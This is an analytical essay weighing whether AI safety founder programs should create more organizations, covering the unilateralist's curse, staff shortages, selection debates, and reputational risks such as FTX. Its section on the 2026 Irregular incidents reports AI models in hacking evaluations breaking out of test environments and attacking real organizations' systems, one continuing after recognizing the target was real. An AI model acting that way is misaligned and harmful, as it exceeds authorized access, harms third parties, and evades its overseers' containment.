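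Relying on a single funder would solve this problem, but that funder's mistakes would be final. A single funder has a 16 percent chance of rejecting a project worth +1, but there is almost no chance that all five would reject it. Several independent funders are probably better for ordinary projects, where the worst likely outcome is wasted money, but funders have good reason to share their assessments before funding the few projects that could do serious, lasting harm.

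### Remedies and their cost

The paper proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to remove the bias. It suggests three ways to do this.

People can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. This is often the best first step, but they may still disagree afterwards. Sharing can also be impossible, because the information may be what some of them want to keep secret.

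Someone who can't consult the others can still allow for the curse by asking what the action is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and decided against it. In one of the paper's examples, where good and bad actions are equally common, each of two people should act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. With four people, this cuts the chance that someone takes a bad action, worth −1, from about 50 percent to 9 percent. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues against treating the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects everyone, however well they reason.

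This caution can lead people with original ideas to drop good projects. Suppose a founder thinks of a project worth +1 and wrongly assumes that three others have considered it too. If the founder therefore waits for an estimate above 1, they will drop the project half the time, compared with 16 percent without the extra caution. Founders may find it hard to tell whether an idea is untried because others rejected it or because nobody thought of it.

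Finally, people can keep their own opinion but let the group decide ("comply in action, defy in thought", in the paper's words). They might follow existing rules, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. If five people with independent errors vote on the action worth −1, a majority will wrongly approve it only about 3 percent of the time. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar the following February.

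The result also depends on who votes. Some people can't take an action because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never acquired the means. Leaving them out makes the vote too favorable to the action. A founder program that asks only its own founders would have this problem, because people who thought the work too dangerous to start are less likely to have joined.

80,000 Hours suggests a stricter rule than a majority vote. Founders should discuss a project with informed people and drop it if a significant minority still expect it to do significant harm. They shouldn't drop it just because others think it will achieve little, since some people will be unexcited about any project. Suppose ten people with independent errors assess a project worth +1, and three objections stop it. If everyone who thinks the project is even slightly harmful objects, the rule will stop it about 20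 percent of the time. The rule will stop fewer good projects if only predictions of serious harm count, as 80,000 Hours intends.

The main objection to conformity is that many good things began with someone who ignored the majority. The paper's example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of the people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Conformity could also silence the insiders at AI companies whom More Light, one of Catalyze's organizations, wanted to help. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes the paper's admission that history doesn't clearly favor conformity. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider vote, including people outside the government, might have backed Ellsberg.

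People's ordinary reluctance to defy a group may also be about right for these situations, in which case consciously conforming more would go too far (Freitas-Groff 2017, *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*). Freitas-Groff accepts that scientists may once have conformed enough, when scholars deferred to the Church, but thinks this is less likely now that scientists win prizes for originality.

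If Kidd is right that AI safety attracts cautious people, general advice to defer more would probably do harm. But founder programs look for people who are unusually willing to act, and the advice may suit them better.

### Which AI safety work fits

Publishing dangerous findings fits the curse best because one person can do it, nobody can take it back, and several groups may hold the same information. 80,000 Hours warns that newcomers who learn how someone could misuse a technology often want to raise the alarm, which may alert people who would misuse it. Newcomers are also less likely to know which details are sensitive. The paper describes a similar case from the 1970s, when staff at *The Progressive* magazine figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm.

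The unilateralist's curse applies less well to approaching governments. A founder can usually get a meeting with an official without asking anyone else in the field, and a bad first proposal may be hard to undo if it shapes how the official thinks about AI. But most meetings have little effect, and officials hear from many other people. The curse is more of a problem where access is rare, for example if a country has one official responsible for AI and a new group is the first to speak to them.

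Only some tests of hazardous capabilities can be run unilaterally. A group can decide alone to test a publicly available model, and its methods or results might help someone misuse the model. But the most sensitive tests use unreleased models with their safeguards switched off, so the developer has to agree. In the worst testing failures of 2026, the developers had fully agreed to the tests.

### The Irregular incidents

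Irregular is an Israeli company that tests how well AI models can hack, so that developers know the risks before release. According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023 as Pattern Labs, after working in research at IBM and Google, and it has about 35 employees. Investors put $80 million into the company in 2025, two years after it was founded.

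In the tests, models had to break into the computers of a made-up company. They were told they had no internet access, but they did. In a few runs, they broke into real organizations' systems, usually mistaking them for part of the exercise.

The fullest first-hand account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's recent disclosure that its models had attacked Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the break-ins before late July, nor had the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached.

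Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. It thought both companies could have prevented the incidents by checking the connection beforehand or watching the tests as they ran, and promised to make changes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Another problem was that one of Anthropic's models kept attacking in four runs after recognizing that its target was real.

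OpenAI (2026) similarly explained that Irregular had set up the test environment wrongly, and that the made-up company's name happened to match a real website, which an OpenAI model then attacked. Irregular accepts both points in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Its staff had checked the name but missed the real site. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Lahav confirmed that the barriers meant to isolate the tests "were not set up as they were intended".

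Most of the responsibility therefore seems to lie with Irregular, which built the test environment and chose the name. But its clients supplied models with reduced safeguards and didn't make sure the environment was closed.

Irregular said in its defense that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were hard to spot because the records of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity. Irregular also typically had only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, and Lahav blamed time pressure as well as human error. Irregular has switched off the affected test, is having people review more of what the models do, and has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about safety. Lahav called the fix "very straightforward" and said it took less than a day, which makes it more worrying that nobody found the fault for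 about three months.

Irregular was less open about the extent of the problem. In August it refused to tell a reporter whether the problem had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Irregular then said that all four companies' disclosures concerned the same issue, and that it had told the developers in late July. It said it had held back its own report so that clients could make their announcements first.

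Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic's three incidents involved three different scenarios. The unlucky choice of name explains only one of the incidents, but the open internet connection could explain all three. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts criticized Irregular for leaving key questions unanswered. Irregular's account didn't give the total number of incidents.

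None of this is an example of the unilateralist's curse, because the developers wanted the tests, Irregular agreed to run them, and the field's other evaluation groups would probably have voted to approve them. Someone needed to check the connection, and asking whether to run the tests wouldn't have helped.

### Would an established organization have done better?

Larger and older organizations had failures that summer too. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating hacked their way out of a controlled environment and then attacked Hugging Face. Stopping them was harder than closing a connection left open by mistake. But OpenAI had also missed warning signs and had serious gaps in its monitoring, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

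The British government's AISI had trouble in July too. It had given models internet access to make a hacking test more realistic, but hadn't clearly told them how they could use it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that models took unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, although investigators found no harm. AISI's monitoring detected the activity three days after the test began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

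AISI therefore noticed its problem far sooner than Irregular did. AISI's monitoring may have been better, but its problem was also easier to see because it affected about one run in twelve, while Irregular's affected fewer than one in 10,000.

Even METR, one of the most respected evaluation groups, had security problems in 2026. In one incident, someone stole an API key, a code that gives software access to an online service. In response, METR required a security review before its researchers put applications online (METR, 2026). These were attacks on METR, not by models it was testing, so they are weak evidence of how well it would have run Irregular's tests.

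These cases give little reason to think that an established organization would have avoided Irregular's mistake. They also don't show that beginners would do as well. Every organization involved had enough experience for AI companies to trust it with their most capable models, or had built those models itself. Newly founded groups, which rarely get that kind of access, have no comparable record.

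Irregular's mistake did unusually wide damage because four competing developers used the same small company. This could be an argument for founding more testing companies. Suppose that a testing company has a 10 percent chance each year of a serious fault that affects all its clients. If one company serves four developers, there is a 10 percent chance each year that all four are affected. If each developer uses a different company, that chance falls to 0.01 percent, but the chance that at least one is affected rises to 34 percent. In both cases, an average of 0.4 developers are affected each year.

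More companies would therefore spread the risk without reducing it. If the new ones made mistakes twice as often, the average would double to 0.8. The new companies could still be worth having if they found dangers that Irregular would miss, or if competition made testers more careful. But competition could also make testers hurry, since developers want results before a release and could hire whichever company promises them soonest.

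## Senior staff and the quality of new organizations

More testing companies would need more people who know how to run one, and experienced people are already scarce in AI safety. Critics worry that founder programs spread them across too many organizations. A related worry is dilution, a fall in a field's average quality or shared understanding as it grows. Experienced people teach newcomers and decide who gets a job or a grant, so a field short of them will probably struggle to maintain its standards.

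### Founder or senior manager?

In a reply to *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Ben West wrote that most people who could found an organization could probably also be middle or senior managers at an existing one. His intuition was that they would do more good there.

Hobbhahn agreed that founding isn't the best move for many people, probably most. He thought the choice depended partly on how much managing they would do elsewhere. Existing groups were hiring so slowly that a new manager was unlikely to build a team as quickly as a founder could. The choice also depended on whether any existing group wanted to pursue the person's research plan, and on whether a handful of organizations with 100 to 500 people between them would be enough to solve the problem.

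West questioned the claim about speed because the usual assumption is that large and small companies grow at about the same percentage rate. At 10 percent annual growth, a 100-person organization adds ten people a year, while a five-person organization adds one every two years. He could imagine reasons why AI safety might be different, but he wasn't sure which Hobbhahn had in mind.

One reason in 2023 was a lack of funding. Another commenter had heard that because of it, the Center for AI Safety wasn't hiring and FAR.AI would hire only one research engineer in the following few months. FAR.AI has since raised over $30 million, so this part of Hobbhahn's case is weaker today.

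The point about research plans still applies, since money doesn't help someone whose employer wants to study something else. Existing groups may have good reasons for turning a plan down, though. Another commenter added that many people live in places without an AI safety organization and can't or won't move. They can't become senior managers at an existing organization, so the field loses less when they found a new one.

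Hobbhahn also considered the worry that new organizations "lock up" people who would do more good at frontier AI companies. He thought those companies could easily hire such people away, since they offer more money, status and computing power. That is probably true of junior staff, but founders are less free to leave because employees depend on them and funders backed them personally.

### Why large organizations are hard to scale

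Magdalena Wache, another reader of Hobbhahn's post, used to think that expanding existing organizations was better than starting new ones. Existing organizations already have managers, operations staff, and more people to work with. But they weren't simply hiring more people, and after talking to staff at a few of them, she concluded that growing is much harder than it looks.

She gave several reasons. Large organizations are harder to manage, and growth doesn't necessarily save much administrative work. Coordinating many people takes more effort, so a big organization changes direction slowly. Its teams also share a reputation, so one team's mistake can hurt the others.

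Coordination does get harder quickly as a team grows. Six people form 15 possible pairs and thirty people form 435, although good managers arrange the work so that most pairs rarely need to talk. Wache saw a similar effect in industry, where companies push staff to work longer hours instead of employing more people part-time. That is weaker evidence, because each extra employee also costs money to recruit and train, whatever the company's size.

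Her reasons explain why an organization of several hundred people might struggle to double in size. They matter less for an organization of ten, and most AI safety organizations are about that size or smaller.

### How large the organizations are

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted 67 active organizations doing technical AI safety work in September 2025, with the equivalent of about 604 full-time staff. Another 49 organizations, with about 500 staff, worked on policy, advocacy and similar work. The technical organizations averaged nine people, a figure that includes only the safety staff at companies like Anthropic and Google DeepMind. More than half had five or fewer people, and the six largest employed over a third of the technical staff.

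These figures offer a rough test of Hobbhahn's claim that founders can build teams quickly. Of the 25 technical organizations McAleese listed as founded in 2023 or 2024, five already had 15 or more staff: AISI, METR, Goodfire, Apollo and Transluce. Eighteen had six or fewer, and the median was three. So a founder can build a team very fast, but most don't. Two of the five also had unusual help, since a government backed AISI and METR began as a team inside an existing research group.

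The numbers are estimates. McAleese found many of the organizations with an AI search tool and judged their size from their websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, while McAleese had estimated 10. He credited the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 people, but someone there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. He also left out many Chinese groups.

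McAleese estimated that the number of technical organizations was growing by 24 percent a year and their total staff by 21 percent. At these rates, the average organization would get slightly smaller each year. But his list gives only one staff figure for each organization, so the staff trend may mostly reflect when organizations started rather than how much they have grown since.

Mergers seem to be rare. McAleese listed three closures and no mergers, though his list could easily have missed some. The clearest case is Coordinal Research, which combined two projects from Catalyze's first cohort when both were still tiny. Larger organizations would find merging harder, because their leaders would have to agree on one research plan and one of them would usually have to give up the top job.

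A project can also start inside an established group and leave later. The Safe AI Forum, which runs international meetings of scientists on extreme risks from AI, began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI. According to FAR.AI's *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, both sides always meant the arrangement to be temporary, and the forum became independent after it obtained its own nonprofit status. Like the in-house projects that Rethink Priorities considered, starting this way gives a founder experienced help from the beginning, but only if the host has senior people with time to provide it.

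### Six people together or in pairs

In an example with invented numbers, six senior researchers can work in one organization or split into three new organizations of two. If they stay together, fundraising, accounts and other administration take 1 working year of their combined time each year, leaving 5 for research and supervision. Each pair would need 0.75 of a year for administration, because even a tiny organization has to write grant proposals and file accounts. The three pairs would have 3.75 years left between them, so to justify the split, the new organizations would have to make up for the loss of 1.25 years of senior time every year.

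The pairs can make up for this by hiring faster. Suppose that each junior employee adds 0.25 of a senior year, after subtracting the time that others spend supervising. The pairs then need 1.25 ÷ 0.25 = 5 more juniors than the single organization to break even. If the single organization hires H people in the first year and each pair hires h, the condition is:

3h = H + 5

So if the single organization hires four people, each pair has to hire three.

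There is also a limit to how many juniors senior people can supervise. If one year of free senior time is enough for four juniors, the single organization can take on 20 but the pairs only 15. This table gives the work done each year, in senior working years, if each pair hires three people a year until it reaches its limit:

| Year | One organization hiring 4 a year | One organization hiring 2 a year | Three pairs hiring 9 a year in total |
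|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

After three years, the pairs and the faster-hiring organization have each done 21 person-years of work. From then on, the single organization is ahead. If it hires only two people a year, the pairs' total work stays higher for eight years. Splitting up therefore makes most sense if existing organizations hire very slowly or if only the next few years matter.

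The result is sensitive to how useful junior staff are. If each junior added only 0.1 of a senior year, the pairs would need 12 or 13 more juniors than the single organization, and they can supervise only 15 altogether. The example also assumes that everyone does equally valuable work in either arrangement, but three pairs might try three different ideas, one of which turns out to be much better than anything the six would have agreed on.

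### Who is in short supply

In the example, supervision limits growth, and several recent sources suggest that this is also true in practice. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring, describes strong programs for young researchers but too few senior researchers to mentor them. It also reports a need in policy work for experienced political operators and for people with both technical and policy skills.

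MATS came to a similar conclusion after interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Organizations didn't have enough senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired very few and turned promising candidates away. AI tools were making this worse by raising the standard new employees have to meet.

Job advertisements are consistent with this. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), a small personal project, looked at 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organizations on June 17. Of these, 46 percent had a senior title and only 6 percent were open to people early in their careers. Senior jobs probably stay open longer, which makes them look more common on any given day. But many senior jobs are never advertised, which has the opposite effect.

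Managers are scarce, as well as researchers. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck and says the technical field lacks executives. Research managers need some knowledge of AI safety research, people skills and management experience, but people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves. Founders need much the same skills as research managers, so a founder program probably competes directly with employers looking for managers.

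Some of the shortage may come from how organizations hire. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* complained that the people hiring often lack expertise in the subject and have no agreed standard for a good candidate, so they become afraid of making a mistake and favor people they already know. Another applicant, with more than 12 years' experience of building organizations, reported being rejected repeatedly for having no background in AI safety.

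If experienced outsiders are going unused, a founder program could employ them without taking anyone from existing groups. 80,000 Hours thinks that project managers and executive coaches can make excellent research managers without being great researchers. Nanda is fine with outsiders founding organizations as long as they have a co-founder who knows the field well. But each partnership still needs one of these insiders, who are scarce.

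Hobbhahn responded to the shortage of mentors by pointing out that all senior people were once junior. He thought many fairly junior people would already make good mentors, and that new organizations would give them a chance to learn. This is reasonable, but learning to mentor takes time. Kidd has written that training researchers is slow, that many drop out, and that they often need an apprenticeship with one of a small group of mentors. A new organization therefore takes up mentors' time when it starts and adds to the supply of mentors later, if it survives long enough.

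### Can selection keep the standard up?

The second dispute is about whether quality falls as the field grows. An influential 2022 memo argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would lower the quality of the field. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd replied that later stages of selection can maintain quality. If publicity attracts many weak candidates, funders and programs like MATS can be selective about whom they fund or admit. Forums can hide poor posts, and as a last resort funders can slow the field's growth by giving less money.

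Kidd also argued that a lower average might not matter. Suppose ten researchers each do 10 units of useful work, and ten weaker researchers join them who each do 4. The average falls from 10 to 7, but the total rises from 100 to 140. The newcomers would reduce the total only if supervising and assessing them took more than 40 percent of the first ten researchers' time.

Kidd pointed out that frontier AI companies have grown two to three times larger each year, apparently without worrying about dilution. Cleo thought companies find selection easier because they care less about whether applicants share their mission. Kidd answered that Anthropic does care about this, particularly for its safety teams, and struggles to find such people.

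Habryka didn't think later stages could maintain the standard. His objection was adverse selection, which occurs when a selection process disproportionately attracts the candidates it should reject, because they gain most from passing. He argued that some people who fail feel the field owes them something, press it to lower its standards, and learn to imitate the signs that selectors look for. In the worst case, they try to make the field's judgement worse so that they can get in. He compared this with elite universities, where he thinks pressure from people who wouldn't have got in decades ago has lowered admission standards and inflated grades.

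Habryka had explained the underlying idea that same week in *Paranoia* (2025), using the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". A lemon is a used car with faults that buyers can't see. Suppose that a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, a lemon is worth $2,000, and half the cars on sale are lemons. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $6,000. If owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they stop selling, so only lemons remain and the price falls to $2,000. The good cars go unsold even though they are worth more to buyers than their owners want for them.

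Grant applicants know more about their own ability and motives than funders do. If enough weak applicants learn to sound like strong ones, funders will trust every applicant less and may ask for more paperwork, give smaller grants or rely on personal connections. Able people with other offers are likely to give up first, leaving funders with a worse set of applicants than before.

Car buyers can solve the problem by paying for an inspection. Habryka replies by imagining that the salesman also runs the inspection business, and another business that certifies inspectors. In AI safety, a place on a training program or a first grant works as a kind of inspection. The more weight funders give it, the more people will want it for its own sake.

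Late rejections may also make enemies. In *Tell people as early as possible it's not going to work out*, Habryka argued that a group's most determined opponents are often former members who had invested a lot before it pushed them out. Kidd's plan has this weakness, because its strict later stages reject people who have put in months or years. But commenters doubted that anyone can reliably spot unsuitable people early. One guessed that, among people who don't post obviously poor material, at least twenty are a good fit for every one who isn't. Another had seen too much selectivity make groups resentful and too alike, and had seen communities break up because their leaders fell out, not because they had let in the wrong people.

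Kidd said he hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants in four years of running selection, though he accepted that it might come later. Another fieldbuilder noted that investment banks, consulting firms and trading companies face applicants who game their tests, and still seem to do fine. But those firms can soon see who makes money, while AI safety often has poor feedback. The fieldbuilder thought the field might have to grow a lot anyway and accept some loss of trust.

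### The evidence from MATS

Kidd and Habryka disagreed most sharply about MATS. According to Kidd, MATS had raised its admission standards in every program for four years. It accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022, its first open round, and 4.3 percent in summer 2025 (about 7 percent of those who completed every stage of the application). He said mentors' ratings of trainees, the jobs they got afterwards and their scores on a standard coding test had consistently improved, although he had no charts ready to show this.

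Habryka found it "very very obvious" that the typical participant had got worse over the last few cohorts. He claimed that by the end of a program, half of them couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. He allowed that they might be better at machine learning, but thought they would contribute less to AI safety. Kidd thought the claim about half the participants was wrong. He did expect that trainees now spent much more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier, and he thought this was good. MATS had offered workshops and reading groups on strategy many times, but few trainees took much part.

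Someone who took part in both the fourth and the eighth cohorts thought that quality had probably gone down slightly overall. The fourth had more people who greatly impressed this participant, but also more who were very incompetent. Some people in the eighth seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it.

The falling acceptance rate doesn't show whether the people accepted are more suitable than before, because it also depends on who applies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 people apply for 100 places and 100 of them are suitable. The program accepts 70 of the suitable people and 30 of the others, an acceptance rate of 33 percent. Three years later, 2,400 people apply for the same number of places, but still only 100 are suitable. The program makes its test harder to pass and accepts 40 of the suitable people and 60 of the 2,300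 others. The acceptance rate has fallen to about 4 percent, but the share of suitable people among those accepted has also fallen, from 70 to 40 percent.

If the number of suitable applicants had instead grown to 800, in line with the total, a test of similar accuracy could have filled almost every place with a suitable person. The acceptance rate would be the same in both cases. Habryka similarly said he would expect the rate to fall if more unsuitable people were applying. Kidd replied that he hadn't offered the figure as proof by itself.

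Mentors' ratings are better evidence, but the mentors have changed too. Habryka suspected that ratings had gone up because more mentors now mainly want skill in machine learning, which MATS has become good at finding. Kidd said this was basically correct and called it "a feature, not a bug". They therefore agree about much of what has happened but disagree about what makes a good trainee. Habryka asked whether MATS had ratings from the same mentors over several years, which would help to show whether trainees had improved by a constant standard.

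Another commenter suggested that the first MATS cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years and had been waiting for a program like it. Most of them have now taken part, so later cohorts include more people who are new to the subject. If this, rather than gaming, is the main cause, a stricter test wouldn't bring the early applicants back.

A MATS mentor thought both men were looking at the wrong thing. The mentor cared less about whether technical researchers worry about existential risk than about whether they want to understand deeply how intelligence works. Most of the projects at a recent MATS event seemed shallow to the mentor, partly because trainees' careers benefit most from work they can easily show to others, a problem that raising a program's entry standard would not necessarily fix.

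Selection still does some good. Kidd compared MATS with SPAR, a remote, part-time program without stipends. SPAR took about 300 people in one round, roughly three times as many as MATS, and Kidd would bet that its average participant has much less impact. Habryka didn't dispute that MATS's selection was better than accepting everyone.

This is indirect evidence about founders, because MATS mainly trains researchers, who, unlike founders, can rely on a senior colleague's plan. If Habryka is right about what trainees understand, the same weakness would matter more in founders, and a coding test would do little to detect it. He also thought large employers push training programs to produce ordinary team members rather than future executives. However, a founder program has some advantages, because it picks far fewer people and can spend weeks getting to know each of them.

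### How fast newcomers can learn

Even a perfect entrance test wouldn't give newcomers the knowledge that a field has built up. One of Kidd's commenters compared the problem to "Eternal September" on an online discussion network in the 1990s. New students used to join the network each September and gradually learn how to behave, until commercial providers began bringing in new users all year round. Newcomers to a field need time to absorb what its members know before they can pass it on to the next group, and if the field grows too fast, they learn mostly from one another instead.

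This problem is more serious when the field grows faster. Ignoring departures, about one in six people in a field that grows by 21 percent a year has been there for less than a year, compared with half in a field that doubles every year. At Hobbhahn's preferred rate of tenfold growth every two years, more than two-thirds would have less than a year's experience, and only a tenth would have more than two years'. McAleese's estimates for technical work are close to 21 percent a year, so the argument is a stronger objection to the growth that some advocates want than to the growth he estimated.

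The commenter also thought that Kidd had underestimated the drawbacks of filtering. It takes money and skilled people's time, and when applications surge, selectors have to reject more of them quickly and will miss some good ones. Strict standards at MATS also don't protect the local groups where people learn before they apply. If those groups fill up with weaker members, promising people will have fewer good peers to learn from, and later programs will get worse applicants.

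A few people probably do most of the valuable research, and the commenter suspected that a high concentration of talent attracts them more than a large field does. Hobbhahn responded to a similar argument in 2023 by saying that nobody can reliably tell in advance who those few will be, and that even they get more done with a team. Both points are consistent with growing the field, but neither shows whether the best people should found organizations or join someone else's.

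### Building slowly

Joe Collman advised Catalyze that it is much better to create a great organization slowly than a mediocre one quickly. The two can easily involve some of the same people, so starting the mediocre organization may prevent the great one.

He thought the expectation of a detailed plan within a few months was one of the most harmful pressures on new organizations, because it favors work that others are already doing. He objected that Hobbhahn, who had suggested starting with replications of other people's research, hadn't considered using that time to understand the problem better and look for new approaches.

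That requires a longer runway, meaning the time an organization can operate on the money it has. A team with six months of funding may have to close if it picks a risky idea that doesn't work out, so it will tend to pick a safe one. Collman considered two years of guaranteed money a more realistic minimum if funders want a team to spend its first six months exploring. For very uncertain projects, he suggested funding the organization for a short period but supporting its members for two years or more. The members could then close the organization without losing their income, which would make it easier to admit that an idea had failed.

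Whether it is better to build slowly depends on how much the organization improves and how much time there is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the same founders could start a mediocre organization after six months that does 5 units of good a year, or a great one after two years that does 20. The great one's total would catch up two and a half years after the founders begin. If the extra preparation raised the yearly figure only from 5 to 8, catching up would take four and a half years. For someone who expects transformative AI in three years, waiting therefore makes sense only if the improvement is large, and founders can rarely know beforehand how large it will be.

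## Damage to the reputation of the field

Founders who move too fast and fail usually lose a year or two of their own time. They can also make things harder for others in the field, because donors, officials and journalists often know only a few AI safety organizations and judge the whole field by those few.

### How one failure affects others

80,000 Hours warns that people sometimes judge everyone in a field by one project's mistakes. This is more likely when the field is small. An official who has met only two AI safety groups, one of them hopeless, can't tell which is typical. If they had met fifty, they could write off the bad one as an exception.

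Fundraising can damage the field's reputation. Suppose a founder is excited about a new idea and pitches it to every rich donor who might be interested, without having thought through the obvious objections. The donors say no and become less willing to meet the next person with a similar idea. If twenty donors might pay for this kind of work and the founder puts off five, the next founder has only fifteen to approach and probably never learns why. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project warned about botched projects partly because they can spoil an area in this way.

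A project can also block an area without offending anyone, because people tend to leave a problem to whoever has announced that they are working on it. 80,000 Hours has heard from several people who decided against starting a local effective altruism group because one already existed, but the existing group soon became neglected or inactive. Founder programs may make this worse by publicizing organizations that are only weeks old. Catalyze's final report had no update on six of its organizations, so someone with the same idea as one of them would have to ask whether anyone was still working on it.

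First impressions are also hard to change. In its early days, 80,000 Hours promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, partly because it brought easy publicity. It has since said several times that most people shouldn't do this, but many still think it is the group's main recommendation. Such impressions can persist because journalists often draw on earlier coverage, and because a group known for a view attracts people who share it. Founders may therefore find their earliest choices the hardest to undo, even though they made them when they knew least.

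### Quiet closures, scandals and mediocre work

Most failures do very little damage to the field's reputation. 80,000 Hours thinks a low-profile project is unlikely to get much attention if it fails. 80,000 Hours' own early mistakes, such as hiring too quickly and marketing itself before it had a good product, mostly just slowed it down. Probably few people outside the field noticed when Luthien's founder moved to another organization. A founder program is therefore unlikely to embarrass the field just because most of its startups close.

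One scandal can easily do more harm to a field's reputation than a hundred quiet closures. The damage grows with the size of the project and with how entertaining the story is. Fraud or violence makes a better story than a failed research plan, and so did the Irregular incidents, in which AI models broke into real companies. Even an irrelevant oddity can help a story spread, as in 80,000 Hours' made-up example of a failed project whose founder turns out to be a devoted fan of My Little Pony.

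Mediocre work damages a field's reputation more slowly. People tend to judge a field by a typical example of its work, just as they think less of a CV with five papers in top journals if it also lists ten that nobody would publish. This complicates Kidd's argument that a lower average doesn't matter as long as the total rises. In the earlier example, ten weaker researchers raised the field's total output by 40 units. If their work put off four strong students who would each have added 10 units, the gain would disappear. The students wouldn't tell anyone why they had chosen another subject, so people in the field might never notice.

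80,000 Hours doesn't want people to become perfectionists about reputation. It thinks reputation matters less in large, established fields, and that work that experts have approved is probably fine to publish. If critics are right that encouragement mostly brings in less experienced founders, mediocre work is probably a more common result than scandal.

### FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded in 2019, is the most expensive example, although it was neither an AI safety organization nor the product of a founder program. Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. As a student he wanted to work on animal welfare. According to Deccan Herald's *FTX's collapse casts a pall on a philanthropy movement*, the philosopher William MacAskill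 suggested that he could do more good by earning a lot of money and giving most of it away.

By 2022 some of that money was going to AI safety. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* lists $500 million for Anthropic and $30 million set aside for AI safety by the Future Fund, which FTX executives had launched. The fund gave $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The people who ran the Future Fund resigned, and in a statement quoted by Fortune (2022), the fund said it had "fundamental questions" about the legitimacy of the businesses that had funded it. Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with fraud that December, and a jury convicted him in 2023.

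Grantees could no longer count on money that FTX had promised, and some feared having to return what they had already received. A bankrupt company's estate can try to recover payments the company made in the two years before it filed. crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety* reported that in October 2023 FTX's estate asked a court for permission to demand records from the center, which had received $6.5 million. The estate alleged that the center had not responded to requests to account for the money voluntarily. The deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* advised that grantees should then be safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had agreed to extend the deadline. An organization that had done nothing wrong could have spent two years unsure how much of its money it could keep.

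The collapse also made people wary of being associated with FTX's donations. Stanford University took down its announcement of a $1.5 million grant for work on preventing pandemics. Experts expected even charities that had never raised money from FTX to become more careful about their donors, according to Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development?* Before the collapse, the trustees of Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, had turned down an offer from FTX's Future Fund after looking into it.

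80,000 Hours calls FTX's collapse a huge setback for the reputation of every cause Bankman-Fried said he wanted to help. It's hard to tell how much of this damage fell on AI safety, because news reports mostly concerned effective altruism and charity in general. Anthropic, by far the largest recipient on the list, has since gone public, so the connection didn't put off its investors. Small nonprofits that depended on a few donors were in a much weaker position.

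The case illustrates a risk from funders more than from founders. New organizations are especially exposed to this risk because they have few donors and small reserves. A crash in AI company valuations could hurt them in much the same way, even if nobody did anything wrong.

### Nonlinear

In September 2023, a LessWrong post set out allegations from two former staff members of Nonlinear, whose founder program helped people start AI safety projects. They alleged low pay, poor boundaries between work and private life, and pressure not to criticize the organization. Nonlinear rejected the allegations as false or misleading, and that December it published a long reply with messages and other records that it thought disproved them. The dispute was about Nonlinear's own staff and did not involve any project it had supported.

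Readers continued to disagree about what had happened, how to value pay that was largely travel and living costs, what the staff had agreed to, and whether the post's publication should have waited for Nonlinear's evidence. The two accounts conflict on too many points for an outsider to settle the matter by reading them.

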